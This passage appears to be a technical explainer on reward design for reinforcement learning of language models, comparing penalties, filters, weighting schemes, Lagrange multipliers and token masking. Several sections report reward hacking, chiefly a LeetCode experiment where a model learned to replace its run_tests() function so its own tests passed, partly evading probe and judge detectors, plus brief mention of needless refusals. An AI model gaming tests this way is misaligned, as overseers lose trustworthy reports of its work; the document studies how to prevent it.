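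*Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training tricks for reasoning models, offers an explanation. Its filter also helped substantially at a limit of 8,000 tokens but very little at 20,000, where outputs grew longer than without it. The 8,000-token limit often cut off promising reasoning, which the filter keeps from being wrongly counted as incorrect. At 20,000 tokens, the cut-off outputs were more often repeating themselves or failing to stop. Counting an endless loop as wrong is accurate, and the filter discards that information. This explanation fits less neatly with the finding that, in models that had already had instruction training, the filter reduced the proportion of cut-off outputs that were stuck in loops.

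On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines numbers to reach a target, *VL Norm* (2025) found no benefit from either of DAPO's methods. The filter produced the longest answers of any method compared. The soft penalty produced the shortest, and the researchers think it restricted the model's exploration too much.

The evidence on coding agents is mixed. DeepSWE's developers reported that training was more stable when they masked rollouts that ran out of context, time or turns. When *SWE-Master* (2026) tried the same thing, reward fell continuously and training eventually collapsed. The paper points out that its model had already had extensive supervised training on long tasks, and that its problems were harder. If harder problems mean more honest failures, the arithmetic above predicts a worse result from the filter, but the paper didn't test that explanation separately.

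### Penalties and filters compared on gamed tests

An experiment from December 2025 compared penalties and filters. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medium and hard programming problems from the website LeetCode. They told the model in each prompt that a function called run_tests() would check its solution, but a loophole let the model replace that function with its own version. An output counted as gaming if it passed only the model's own tests. A pass earned 3 points and correct formatting earned 0.5.

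Before training, the model tried to replace the tests in 0.09% of outputs. In every run without an intervention, it found the loophole within about 80 to 100 steps. By the end, the model gamed the tests in about 79% of outputs, and in another 14% it solved the problem but also wrote its own test function.

The researchers then added detectors that flagged gaming. In some runs a flagged output lost 3 points, and in others a filter removed it from both the update and the group average. They used a perfect detector that compared each output with the real tests, a probe (a simple classifier that read the model's internal activations), and a judge (another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5). They ran each combination with three random seeds.

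| Detector | Accuracy during training | Used as a penalty | Used as a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | about 0% of outputs gamed | 0.9% of outputs gamed |
| Probe | about 80% with the penalty | 0% gamed | one run of three learned to game |
| Judge | about 50% | no run above 20% gamed | two runs of three learned to game |

They also simulated weaker detectors by flipping some of the perfect detector's labels. At 90% accuracy, an average of 15% of outputs were still gamed under the penalty, because the model learned to game in one of the three runs. At 70% accuracy, no penalty run went above 20%. The more accurate detector probably did worse by chance, since each setting had only three seeds. Across the two simulated detectors, penalties reduced gaming more than filters did, but they also harmed the model's coding more. Over the whole experiment, gaming passed 20% in four filter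 runs and one penalty run.

The failed penalty run has a simple explanation. The penalty took away only what gaming had gained, so a caught output still kept its 0.5 for formatting. With nine in ten caught, gaming earned an average of

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8$$

while an honest wrong answer earned 0.5. The researchers calculate that a penalty of 4 points would have brought the average for gaming down to −0.1. More generally, if false alarms are rare, the penalty has to exceed the gain from gaming divided by the share of gamed outputs that the detector catches. Here that means more than 3 / 0.9, or about 3.3 points.

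A filter has no setting that does this. The outputs it catches get an advantage of zero, those it misses get a large positive advantage, and honest wrong answers in the same group get a negative one. As long as the detector misses anything, gaming has a higher average advantage than honest failure. Most of the filter runs still avoided an outbreak of gaming, perhaps because the model gamed so rarely at first that few missed examples entered the update in only 200 steps.

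Even a perfect filter lets through outputs that can lead to gaming. The researchers had expected perfect detection to eliminate the problem, and they traced the remaining 0.9% to outputs that resembled gaming without counting as it. Some replaced the tests and also solved the problem, while others replaced the tests but failed their own version. The filter ignored all of these, and whenever one solved the problem, training reinforced everything in it, including the replacement tests. A penalty for full gaming also discouraged replacing the tests, the behaviour these outputs shared with it.

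The perfect filter looked considerably worse when tested on more seeds. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that gaming emerged in four of ten seeds, although the filter removed every gamed rollout. Outputs that attempted the trick came to make up most of the remaining outputs. The paper's remedy is to pair the filter with a detector that has many false alarms, which also removes many of the attempts.

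This may also explain why the probe did so well as a penalty. It was less accurate than the simulated 90% detector, whose errors were random, but its false alarms may have fallen on outputs that were on the way to gaming, where a penalty is still useful. The researchers didn't confirm this. The judge was right only about half the time, but it caught roughly 85% to 95% of gamed outputs. The share of gamed outputs caught seems to matter more for stopping gaming than overall accuracy does.

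False alarms reduced coding performance. With the judge, both methods produced models that coded clearly worse than a model trained without the loophole, but with the perfect detector they coded better, which the researchers could not fully explain. At the same detector accuracy, models trained with filtering scored 2.3 percentage points higher on coding than models trained with penalties. Wrongly filtering out a good solution loses one example, whereas wrongly penalising it trains the model against it. But filtering can fail badly when there are many false alarms. In one probe run, the filter was removing more than half of all outputs, and the few gamed ones it missed came to dominate the update.

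Models can also learn to exploit an imperfect detector, whether the developer uses it to penalise or to discard.

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) gave two small models a similar loophole and limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update. The fewer they allowed, the sooner the models started gaming. On easier problems, where honest success was more common, one of the two models never did. A filter that removes correct solutions by mistake has the same effect as this limit, since honest solutions are rewarded less often.

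Wu and Tang's results also show that a penalty can leave much of the gaming in place. Without an intervention, 99.9% of Phi-4-mini's outputs showed gaming, and a penalty based on a language model judge cut this to 31.6%. They also tested a score based on the model's internal activations. Shrinking the reward in proportion to this score cut gaming to 24.9%, while subtracting a penalty based on it cut gaming only to 64.8%. They suggest that shrinking works better because it takes the most from outputs with high rewards, where gaming is effective, and little from outputs that fail without gaming.

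The December 2025 experiment included one method that needs no detector, called inoculation prompting. During training, a system prompt asks the model to exploit loopholes, and at test time the developer removes it. The idea is that the model will connect gaming with the request and stop when nobody asks for it. Protection was modest and varied widely: some runs gamed little at test time, and others gamed almost as if there had been no intervention. The prompt that protected best also reduced coding performance most. (A related method, recontextualization, generates outputs under one prompt and trains on them under another.)

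*Countdown-Code* (2026) had more success with inoculation prompting, which nearly eliminated gaming at test time in its number puzzles. It compared the method with flat penalties of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 for detected gaming, and with removing every gamed example from the supervised training data before reinforcement learning. All of these methods kept gaming below 20%, but only the penalties and the cleaned data preserved performance on the real task. With cleaned data, gaming stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning.

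The filter in that last result avoided Composer's problem because the supervised examples were a fixed set, and the model could not produce more of the kind that the filter removed.

### Choosing a response

A penalty suits any fault that the model can produce for itself, such as a malformed call or a replaced test function. It should be large enough that the fault earns no more on average than an honest failure, counting the cases that the detector misses. With a 0-or-1 task reward, the developer can often do this without an added term by giving a broken output 0, as for any other failure. An honest attempt then scores better on average because it sometimes succeeds. A larger penalty makes sense when missed cases earn a high reward, as they did in the LeetCode experiment, but it also penalises each false alarm more heavily.

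Discarding is safest when the model did not cause the fault, for instance when a server crashes or the answer on file for a question is wrong. Timeouts are less clear, because an agent can cause one by wasting time. When a tight length limit cuts off many answers that would have been correct, it also makes sense to discard the cut-off answers, but only until most of those still being cut off are loops. Keeping the discarded answers in the group average preserves some of the pressure to finish. A filter that depends on a detector should cover attempts as well as successful gaming, and the developer should watch how much it removes. Group Filtered Policy Optimization fixes that number in advance.

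Sometimes the developer should neither discard nor penalise a flagged output. A cut-off answer needs no further treatment if the task reward already gives it 0, as in Skywork's final recipe. If the model can overwrite its own tests, the developer should remove its access to them. Wu and Tang, who left this loophole open to study it, say restricting a model's permissions is generally simpler than the method they propose.

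## Rewriting the combined reward

A developer who keeps a length or format rule in the reward can still change the rule's weight, when it applies, and how the training algorithm combines it with the task reward. The easiest fix is to lower the weight, and the most elaborate is to set a target and have the training code adjust the weight to meet it.

### Lowering the weight

A smaller bonus limits how much accuracy a model can give up and still increase its total reward, but the bonus may have to be much smaller. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained reasoning models at NVIDIA on competition maths, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 1 for any answer of at most 4,000 tokens, whether or not it was correct. This is the running example with a bonus of 1 instead of 0.2.

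A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached the maximum reward for length within about 100 steps, while its correctness dipped. Correctness then recovered, but under standard GRPO it began to fall again after about 400 steps. The longest outputs in each batch also grew sharply at that point, although the average length reward stayed near its maximum.

Liu and colleagues tried smaller weights for the length reward with DeepSeek-R1-7B. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed little; under GRPO, the share of AIME 2024 answers over the length limit moved by less than half a percentage point. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly loosened the constraint.

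The researchers' explanation is that a model will pursue the easier reward whatever its weight. The exchange rate suggests a more specific reason. At a weight of 1, a short answer earns at least as much on average as a long one, however inaccurate it is. At 0.5, long answers earn more only on questions where they are over 50 percentage points more accurate, which is probably rare. At 0.25, the gap only has to exceed 25 points, which should be much more common. In groups where every answer earns the same task reward, GRPO's division by the standard deviation cancels the weight anyway.

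### Paying the bonus only for correct answers

A conditioned bonus pays nothing for a wrong answer. In the running example, a correct short answer earns 1 + *b*, a correct long one earns 1, and any wrong answer earns 0. Short answers then earn more on average whenever

$$p_S\,(1 + b) > p_L$$

Here are the accuracies above which short answers pay better:

| Accuracy of long answers | Bonus *b* | Bonus for any short answer | Bonus for correct short answers only |
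|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.2 | 40% | 50% |
| 60% | 1 | 0% | 30% |
| 15% | 0.2 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 15% | 1 | 0% | 7.5% |

At *b* = 0.2, conditioning raises the break-even accuracy from 40% to 50%, which reduces the incentive to give up accuracy but does not remove it. A model that moves from long answers at 60% accuracy to short ones at 51% still raises its average reward from 0.60 to 0.612. In general, a model that makes this switch can lose up to a fraction *b*/(1 + *b*) of its correct answers before its average reward falls. That fraction is a sixth when *b* is 0.2 and a half when *b* is 1.

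The biggest improvement is on hard questions. A one-word guess that is always wrong now gets no reward, and a group containing only wrong answers once again produces no update.

When Liu and colleagues conditioned the length reward on correctness, the early drop in correctness was much smaller. Under GRPO, AIME accuracy after training was 53.3% instead of 50.2%, but 29.2% of answers exceeded the limit instead of 2.1%. The length reward's weight also became usable as a control, because reducing it from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the share of long answers, which it had not done before.

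Conditioning has also helped with terms other than length. *H²R* (2026) rewards the quality of a model's mathematical reasoning, but gives nothing if the answer is wrong. In an ablation, it reports that accuracy was 4.35 percentage points lower when wrong answers could earn some reward, and 6.52 points lower with a plain weighted sum. The percentages are consistent with a test of only 46 problems, where the gaps would be two and three answers. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs, describes a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and recommends making the other rewards depend on correctness in such runs.

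A conditioned bonus can still lead GRPO to suppress correct answers. Let *s* be the share of a group's answers that are correct and short, and *w* the share that are wrong. The group's average reward is 1 + *sb* − *w*, and a correct long answer earns 1, so its advantage is negative whenever

$$s\,b > w$$

Correct long answers get a negative advantage once correct short answers outnumber wrong answers by more than five to one at *b* = 0.2, or by any margin at *b* = 1. If every answer is correct, the long ones get a negative advantage for any positive *b*, and dividing by the standard deviation makes that advantage as large for a small *b* as for a large one.

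A penalty that grows with length has the same problem. *DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which three of six answers are correct, and those three are 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens long. A length penalty on correct answers lowers their rewards from 1 to 0.73, 0.6 and 0.2. The advantage of the longest one then falls from 1 to −0.17, so training discourages it along with the wrong answers. Li and colleagues avoid this by comparing correct answers only with each other when applying the length term, so a long correct answer gets a weaker positive signal but never a negative one. On GSM8K, their method shortened a small model's outputs by 77% and reduced its performance by 1.1%, while the next-best method shortened them by 68% and reduced performance by 4.3%.

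Conditions can also be too strict. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to plan a car's path. One version of the reward fell to zero if the car broke any of several rules, such as staying on the road. After training with it, the model's driving score on real scenes had fallen from 0.651 to 0.612. The researchers attribute this to a loss of signal, since a plan with one fault received no more reward than a plan with several. A bonus for an early step towards success carries the same risk. If the model receives the bonus only when it solves the task, the bonus can't help a model that never solves it to start learning.

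### Normalising each reward separately

Changing the reward formula leaves one problem in place. GRPO adds the rewards together before comparing the answers, so the algorithm sees only each answer's total. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two rollouts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), standardises each reward across the group first and then adds the results. These are the advantages for the two rollouts:

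| First rollout earns | Second rollout earns | GRPO | GRPO without division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | one reward | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| nothing | both rewards | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| one reward | both rewards | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| one reward | the other reward | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The values are 0.71 rather than 1 because this calculation uses *G* − 1. GRPO treats the first three cases as identical, so an answer that scores higher than the other answer on both rewards gets the same advantage as one that scores higher on only one. GDPO gives twice the advantage for scoring higher on both.

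The last row matters more for specification gaming. If one answer is correct but long and the other is short but wrong, all three methods rate them equally. Separate normalisation preserves more information about the rewards, but the developer still has to specify, through weights or a condition, which reward matters more.

With a weight $w_k$ for each reward $r_k$, the GDPO advantage of rollout *i* is

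$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

A second normalisation over the whole batch then keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. The weight multiplies the result of the first division, so that division can't cancel it. In a group of four wrong answers, one of them short, a length weight of 0.2 gives the short answer an advantage of +0.35 and the others −0.12 before the batch normalisation, which is a fifth of what GRPO gives them.

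Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B with both algorithms and both versions of the length reward. The last column averages accuracy over AIME 2024 and four other maths benchmarks:

| Training | AIME accuracy | AIME answers over 4,000 tokens | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% | 68.0% |
| GRPO, bonus for any short answer | 50.2% | 2.1% | 68.3% |
| GRPO, conditioned bonus | 53.3% | 29.2% | 68.3% |
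| GDPO, bonus for any short answer | 53.1% | 0.2% | 68.9% |
| GDPO, conditioned bonus | 57.7% | 12.3% | 70.3% |

Under GDPO, conditioning the bonus raised AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, but it also raised the share of answers over the length limit from 0.2% to 12.3%. In effect, the model went back to writing long answers to some hard questions, where length was worth more than the bonus. Only this version beat the untrained model's 55.4% on AIME, and the 2.3-point margin is less than one problem on the 30-problem test. A safer reading is that training preserved the original accuracy while cutting the share of overlong answers to about a seventh. Under GRPO, the model trained with the conditioned bonus gained on AIME but lost about a point on each of three other benchmarks, so its average did not change.

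Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on why the developer wants short answers. The tests allowed up to 32,000 tokens. If the product cut answers off at 4,000, the 12.3% of the conditioned model's answers that exceed the limit would fail, and its AIME accuracy could fall to 45.4%. The GDPO model with the unconditioned bonus would lose at most 0.2 points and still score 52.9% or more. Conditioning therefore suits a preference for brevity better than a hard limit. For a hard limit, the same team's *DLER* recipe kept AIME accuracy steady without a separate bonus.

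GDPO also did better than GRPO when the rewards hardly conflicted. A 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to call tools from a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, GDPO averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct format, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% for GRPO.

A third version, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation, reached 29.3% accuracy but 0% correct format. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. Another possible cause is that the format reward was small compared with the correctness score, and without the division nothing amplified it in groups where all responses scored the same on correctness. Removing the division is the simplest way to stop GRPO from amplifying small reward terms that a model games, but it also weakens the small terms that a developer wants.

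Other teams' results with GDPO are mixed. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, found it about 2% more accurate than GRPO on average. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that a small model held its peak accuracy when the rewards were normalised separately, but peaked early and drifted down when they were added before normalisation. Verma titles a chapter "GDPO: The Per-Channel Idea That Failed". Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained coding models of four sizes with seven rewards each. GDPO's average accuracy was within 0.2 points of GRPO's at the three smaller sizes and 1.6 points higher at the largest.

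Separate normalisation brings the distortion already seen in *CONCUR*, where a small fault in a correct answer could cost more than a wrong answer. Under GRPO, a reward that varies more has more influence on the total, a bias that *MO-GRPO* (2025) identified and corrected with a similar method before GDPO. Dividing each reward by its own standard deviation removes that bias, but the size of the length term relative to the task reward then becomes

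$$b_{\text{effective}} = w\,\frac{\text{std}(\text{task reward})}{\text{std}(\text{length reward})}$$

In a group of 16 answers, of which 8 are correct and 15 are short, the standard deviations are 0.5 for correctness and 0.24 for length, so a nominal weight of 0.5 on the length reward acts like a bonus of about 1.03. The length term gets stronger as the model approaches full compliance, which may help explain why GDPO left so few answers over the limit. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a related result for GRPO, that the update after the division gets noisier as the variance of the rewards for a prompt shrinks. GDPO divides once for each reward, so a single nearly constant reward is enough to add that noise.

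Hu and colleagues keep the sum of rewards in the numerator but compute the denominator from the correlations between the rewards. If only the length reward varies in a group, this denominator is 1, so a small bonus stays small. Their method had the highest average accuracy at all four model sizes, ahead of GRPO by 0.8 to 4.2 points. However, the formula looks risky when rewards conflict. With two rewards, if every short answer in a group is wrong and every long one is right, the correlations sum to zero. That leaves only a tiny safety constant in the denominator, so the advantages become very large. A developer using the method to encourage short answers should set a minimum value for the denominator.

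### Capping the term or phasing it out

A cap limits how much an output can collect from a term that accumulates. A bonus of 0.05 per tool call, for instance, can become

$$\min(0.05\,n,\; 0.1)$$

for *n* calls. Ten calls then earn 0.1 instead of 0.5. The cap takes the place of *b* in the exchange rate, so the model can profitably give up at most 10 percentage points of accuracy. It can still collect the 0.1 with two useless calls.

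Capping a penalty creates the opposite problem. *Read Before You Use* (2026), on models that answer questions from stored images and text, uses a length penalty that starts at twice the length of the reference answer and rises linearly to a maximum of 0.5 at four times the reference length. The cap prevents one enormous answer from dominating its group, but an answer forty times the reference length gets the same penalty as one four times the length, so the penalty gives no incentive to shorten it unless the model can get it below four times.

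The best test of capping used a learned reward model instead of a hand-designed term. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, trained a small chat model with PPO and compared its replies with the original model's. Past a certain reward, the trained model won a smaller share of these comparisons even as its reward kept rising. A fixed ceiling on the reward reduced this decline. Clipping the reward to within one standard deviation of its running average did not, perhaps because those bounds move up as the rewards rise.

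Fu and colleagues got their best results from a smooth cap. They subtracted a reference reply's score from each reply's score and passed the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises fastest near zero and flattens towards 1. But they call reward hacking "ultimately unavoidable" if training goes on long enough, and present the cap as a way to widen the range of good stopping points. A cap makes no difference to a length or format bonus that is already a fixed amount given once.

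Phasing out removes the term before training ends. Forbes and colleagues describe a method called Policy-Invariant Explicit Shaping, which multiplies the added term by a coefficient that starts at 1 and falls in equal steps to zero. After *n* episodes the coefficient is

$$\zeta_n = \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{n}{C}\right)$$

where *C* sets how long the decay takes. Once it reaches zero, the task reward alone decides which behaviour is best. The developer must leave enough training after that for the model to unlearn any gaming. If a model has stopped writing long answers altogether, it has no long successes to reinforce, and removing the brevity bonus may not bring them back. On Montezuma's Revenge, the video game with very rare rewards, the method did no better than leaving the exploration bonus on throughout.

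Phasing out a reward term makes sense when the term helps the model get started, such as a bonus for trying a tool. Like potential-based shaping, a phased-out term can't produce a lasting preference for short answers. Standard GRPO also prevents a gradual decay in groups with equal task rewards, because normalising cancels the coefficient and the bonus keeps its full strength until the coefficient reaches zero. A developer can make the bonus fade gradually by applying the coefficient after normalising, as GDPO does with its weights.

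Some developers do the reverse and phase a penalty in. Chen and colleagues train a model to summarise an image as a list of facts and then answer a question from the list. For a correct answer, the reward for a compact list is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \lambda(t) \times \text{relative length}}$$

and for a wrong answer it is 0. The coefficient λ(*t*) rises from zero over the first part of training, so the model can learn to write a usable list before it has to write a short one. As with any delayed length penalty, the usual trade-off returns at full strength.

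### Setting a target and adjusting the weight automatically

In every repair so far, the developer has to guess a weight. A Lagrange multiplier lets the developer state a limit instead, such as an average of 4,000 tokens, while the training code finds the weight. The objective is

$$\text{average task reward} - \lambda\left(\frac{\text{average length}}{\text{target}} - 1\right)$$

and after each step the code updates the multiplier λ:

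$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\left(\frac{\text{average length}}{\text{target}} - 1\right)\right)$$

The step size α sets how fast λ changes. λ grows when the average output is longer than the target, which increases the penalty on length, and shrinks when the average is below the target. Suppose λ starts at 0.1, α is 0.005 and the maths model averages 6,000 tokens. Each step then adds 0.0025 to λ, so the penalty doubles in 40 steps if the length doesn't change.

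Used directly as a reward, this formula pays a bonus of nearly λ for an almost empty answer. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, therefore charge only for length above the target. They also clip the reward to between −1 and 1. Because wrong answers already score −1, the clipping means that only correct answers lose anything for length, so the penalty is conditioned on correctness without a separate rule. Their results, averaged over four maths benchmarks, compare a fixed weight with an adjusted one:

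| Model and target | Weight | Accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | | 33.1% | 15,727 |
| Target of 4,000 | fixed | 31.5% | 6,635 |
| Target of 4,000 | adjusted | 33.9% | 5,873 |
| 4 billion parameters, before training | | 75.5% | 19,553 |
| Target of 12,000 | fixed | 73.5% | 15,953 |
| Target of 12,000 | adjusted | 74.6% | 14,428 |
| Target of 8,000 | fixed | 69.9% | 12,072 |
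| Target of 8,000 | adjusted | 70.1% | 12,042 |

The adjusted weight did better at the looser target for each model. At 8,000 tokens it made almost no difference, and both versions lost more than five points. Automatic adjustment can find the weight needed to meet a target, but it can't detect that the target is too tight. Once λ settles, it acts like any fixed weight and gives the model the same incentive to trade accuracy for shorter outputs.

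The limit also applies only on average. *LACONIC* (2026) treats this as an advantage, because the model can use more tokens on hard problems if it uses fewer on easy ones. A product that needs every answer under 4,000 tokens would need a different method. Where accuracy matters more than the exact length, the developer can set a minimum level of performance and shorten the outputs as far as that allows, as *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) does.

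Girgis and colleagues tested a similar arrangement on GSM8K. The model earned reward for short answers, subject to targets for correctness, format and giving a whole number. They compared it with GDPO at three model sizes:

| Model size | GDPO: correct | GDPO: average length | Constrained: correct | Constrained: average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 62.9% | 297 | 71.2% | 293 |
| 3 billion | 77.0% | 330 | 80.2% | 350 |
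| 7 billion | 76.8% | 127 | 88.7% | 257 |

The accuracy gap is widest at 7 billion parameters, but the constrained model's outputs were also twice as long. The smallest models are a fairer comparison because their outputs were about equally long. Among these, the constrained model was 8.3 points more accurate.

The multipliers worked properly only when Girgis and colleagues normalised each signal separately. Adding the rewards before normalising them gives all the terms one shared standard deviation, so raising one multiplier changes the influence of every other term. With this method, the 7-billion-parameter model got only 73.1% right. In the driving experiment, the multiplier for staying on the road rose almost to its maximum, but the model still fell short of the required level.

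This method needs a reliable way to recognise a violation. On GSM8K, a program can check the answer and the format, so the measured rate of violations is close to the real one. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried constrained optimisation on chat models whose faults are harder to define, such as padding and needless refusals. They trained a network to reconstruct the reward the model seemed to be optimising, and split that reward into interpretable features. They then found the features unusually active in known examples of gaming, and used a multiplier to keep those features' average contribution below a ceiling.

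In a test where a second reward model stood in for true quality, the gap between the training score and true quality fell from 1.86 to 0.45, and the rate of refusing harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.8%. A fixed penalty on the same features did about as well, with a gap of 0.41 and a refusal rate of 8.2%, while an ordinary length penalty left the gap at 1.32. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from knowing which features to penalise.

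To find those features, Beigi and colleagues needed roughly 100 to 500 labelled examples of the gaming they wanted to stop, so someone had to notice it first. The multiplier also responds only to what the detector measures. If the model learns a kind of padding that the detector misses, the measured violations fall, λ shrinks, and the penalty weakens while the padding continues.

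## Constraining what the model generates during training

A reward can penalize a violation only after the model has produced it. The developer's sampling software can prevent some violations by blocking forbidden tokens, ending the output at a limit, inserting its own text or changing the model's instructions.

### Masking forbidden tokens

Before the model draws its next token, a mask sets the probabilities of forbidden tokens to zero and rescales the others to add up to 1. Suppose the model gives tokens A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, and a rule forbids C. The probabilities of A and B add up to 0.7, so they become 0.5 / 0.7 = 0.714 and 0.2 / 0.7 = 0.286.

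The training update has to use the rescaled probabilities too. The model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. If a rollout contains A and has an advantage of +1, the update raises A's score in proportion to 1 minus its probability, and lowers every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability:

| Token | Original probability | Rescaled probability | Change in score, using rescaled | Change in score, using original |
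|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.714 | +0.286 | +0.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.286 | −0.286 | −0.2 |
| C (forbidden) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | −0.3 |

With the original probabilities, more than half of the downward push falls on C, which the model could not have chosen. In a failed rollout the signs reverse, and the update makes C more likely. GRPO's advantages average zero over a group, so this effect cancels at the first token, which every rollout chooses from the same starting point. It doesn't cancel at later points from which most rollouts fail.

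A second reason to use the rescaled probabilities is that PPO and GRPO divide each token's probability under the current model by its probability at the time of sampling, and use this ratio to limit the size of an update. With a common setting, they stop suppressing a token once the ratio falls below 0.8. If the sampler records 0.714 for A but the training code computes 0.5, the ratio is 0.7 before any update. The algorithm therefore does not suppress A in failed rollouts, but still reinforces it in successful ones. The same happens to B, because 0.2 / 0.286 is also 0.7.

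DeepSeek met this problem when training a large model. Its sampler considers only the most probable tokens at each step, which masks the rest. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the mismatch between sampling and updating destabilised training, so DeepSeek saves each mask during sampling and applies it again in the update. DeepSeek found that this helped keep the model's language consistent, but gives no figures. It also kept a language-consistency reward and a length penalty for reasoning tasks alongside the masks.

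### Masks and penalties compared in a strategy game

The clearest test of masking against penalties was done before masking was used in language model training. In *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, Huang and Ontañón (2020) trained agents with PPO to gather resources in a simple strategy game. An agent earned 1 point for harvesting a resource and another for bringing it back to base. To act, it first had to choose a square containing a unit it could command. Usually only two squares qualified, so a random choice was valid 12.5% of the time on a 4×4 map and 0.35% on a 24×24 map.

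Some agents had a mask that blocked invalid squares. Others could choose any square but lost 0, 0.01, 0.1 or 1 point for each invalid action. A third group sampled with the mask but updated with the original probabilities. These are the average scores at the end of training, over four random seeds:

| Map | Penalty of 0.01 | Mask, rescaled update | Mask, original probabilities in update |
|---|---|---|---|
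| 4×4 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 59.6 |
| 10×10 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 16×16 | 1.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| 24×24 | 0.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |

A penalty of 0.01 did at least as well as any other penalty on every map. In most penalised runs, the agents learned to almost never choose invalid squares, but on the larger maps they gathered almost nothing. With a penalty of 1, they scored zero even on the smallest map. An agent can avoid every penalty without doing the task, and if it rarely finds the task reward, it has little reason to do anything else.

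The results in the last column make the case for rescaling less clear. Agents trained with the original probabilities scored about as well as the correctly masked agents, and on the smallest map they even learned to cross to the other side for more resources. But their behaviour changed much more sharply between updates, and on the largest map they needed 49% of the training steps to master the task, compared with 18% for the correctly masked agents.

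The gap between masks and penalties is probably smaller for language models. These agents started training with no information about which squares were valid, whereas a language model has usually been trained on plenty of well-formed text and tool calls. A penalty for bad format is therefore unlikely to keep it from ever producing a correct answer.

### Grammars for structured output

When a rule covers a whole output, such as a data record with fixed fields, developers can write the rule as a grammar and mask every token that would violate it.

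Masking invalid tokens guarantees valid form, but it can distort the content. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) notes that masking each step isn't the same as sampling whole outputs from the model and keeping only the valid ones. Suppose only two outputs are valid. The model gives the first token of one a probability of 0.8 and the rest of that output 0.01. It gives the first token of the other 0.2 and the rest 0.5. Without a mask, the model would write the second output 12.5 times as often as the first (0.1 against 0.008). With a mask, it writes the first output 80% of the time, because after the first token the mask leaves only one way to continue. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) derives the general rule that masking favours outputs that pass through points where the model put little probability on any allowed token.

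*GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari et al., 2026) gives a real example from a task that translates English into the written names of signs in a sign language. The model started with "THE", which it had given a probability of 82%. The grammar had no sign named just "THE", so the mask forced the model to complete "THEREFORE-DESC", to which it had given almost no probability.

*Constrained Decoding* (2026) argues that if the prompt, required format and reasoning stay the same, using a grammar to constrain the final answer generally improves it by moving probability from invalid answers to valid ones. Constraining the reasoning can also help, but only under an extra condition on which reasoning the grammar allows. For the maths model, this suggests applying the grammar only to the answer box and leaving the reasoning unconstrained.

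Tuccio and colleagues used reinforcement learning to help models work within a grammar. They trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and every rollout obeyed the grammar. The reward had no term for format and didn't need correct answers for comparison. A frozen copy of the model scored how likely each output was given the input, and how well the input could be reconstructed from the output. Across three tasks, training improved scores by an average of 9.8 points over the untrained model using the same grammar.

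They used the original probabilities in the update because they wanted to train the model to produce valid outputs without the constraint. Rescaling would have hidden how unlikely a forced continuation was under the model. Their algorithm doesn't divide by the sampling probability, so it avoids the clipping problem described above. A developer using standard GRPO can't assume that the original probabilities are safe to use, because GRPO's update includes that ratio.

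The grammar did not stop the model from exploiting the rest of the reward. One task was to fill in fields for the people, organisations and places named in a sentence. With only the first score as its reward, the smallest model left blank 23.7% of the fields that should have been filled, up from 8.6% before training. A blank field is always valid, and the frozen model assigned it a high probability. Adding the reconstruction score with a weight of a quarter cut the figure to 7.9%. Using the reconstruction score alone cut it to 2.1%, but overall accuracy also fell, probably because the model filled fields with the wrong names. With the format term removed, the researchers still had to balance two rewards that the model could exploit.

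### A hard limit on length

For the maths model, the simplest constraint is to stop every output at 4,000 tokens. This still penalises length, because an answer cut off before its conclusion scores zero. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) classifies truncation as a special case of a length reward. The penalty is the largest possible that doesn't score a correct answer below a wrong one. With the bonus of 0.2, short answers needed more than 40% accuracy to earn a higher average reward than long answers that were right 60% of the time. With the limit, short answers earn more at any accuracy above zero, so a hard limit is a poor way to express a mild preference for brevity.

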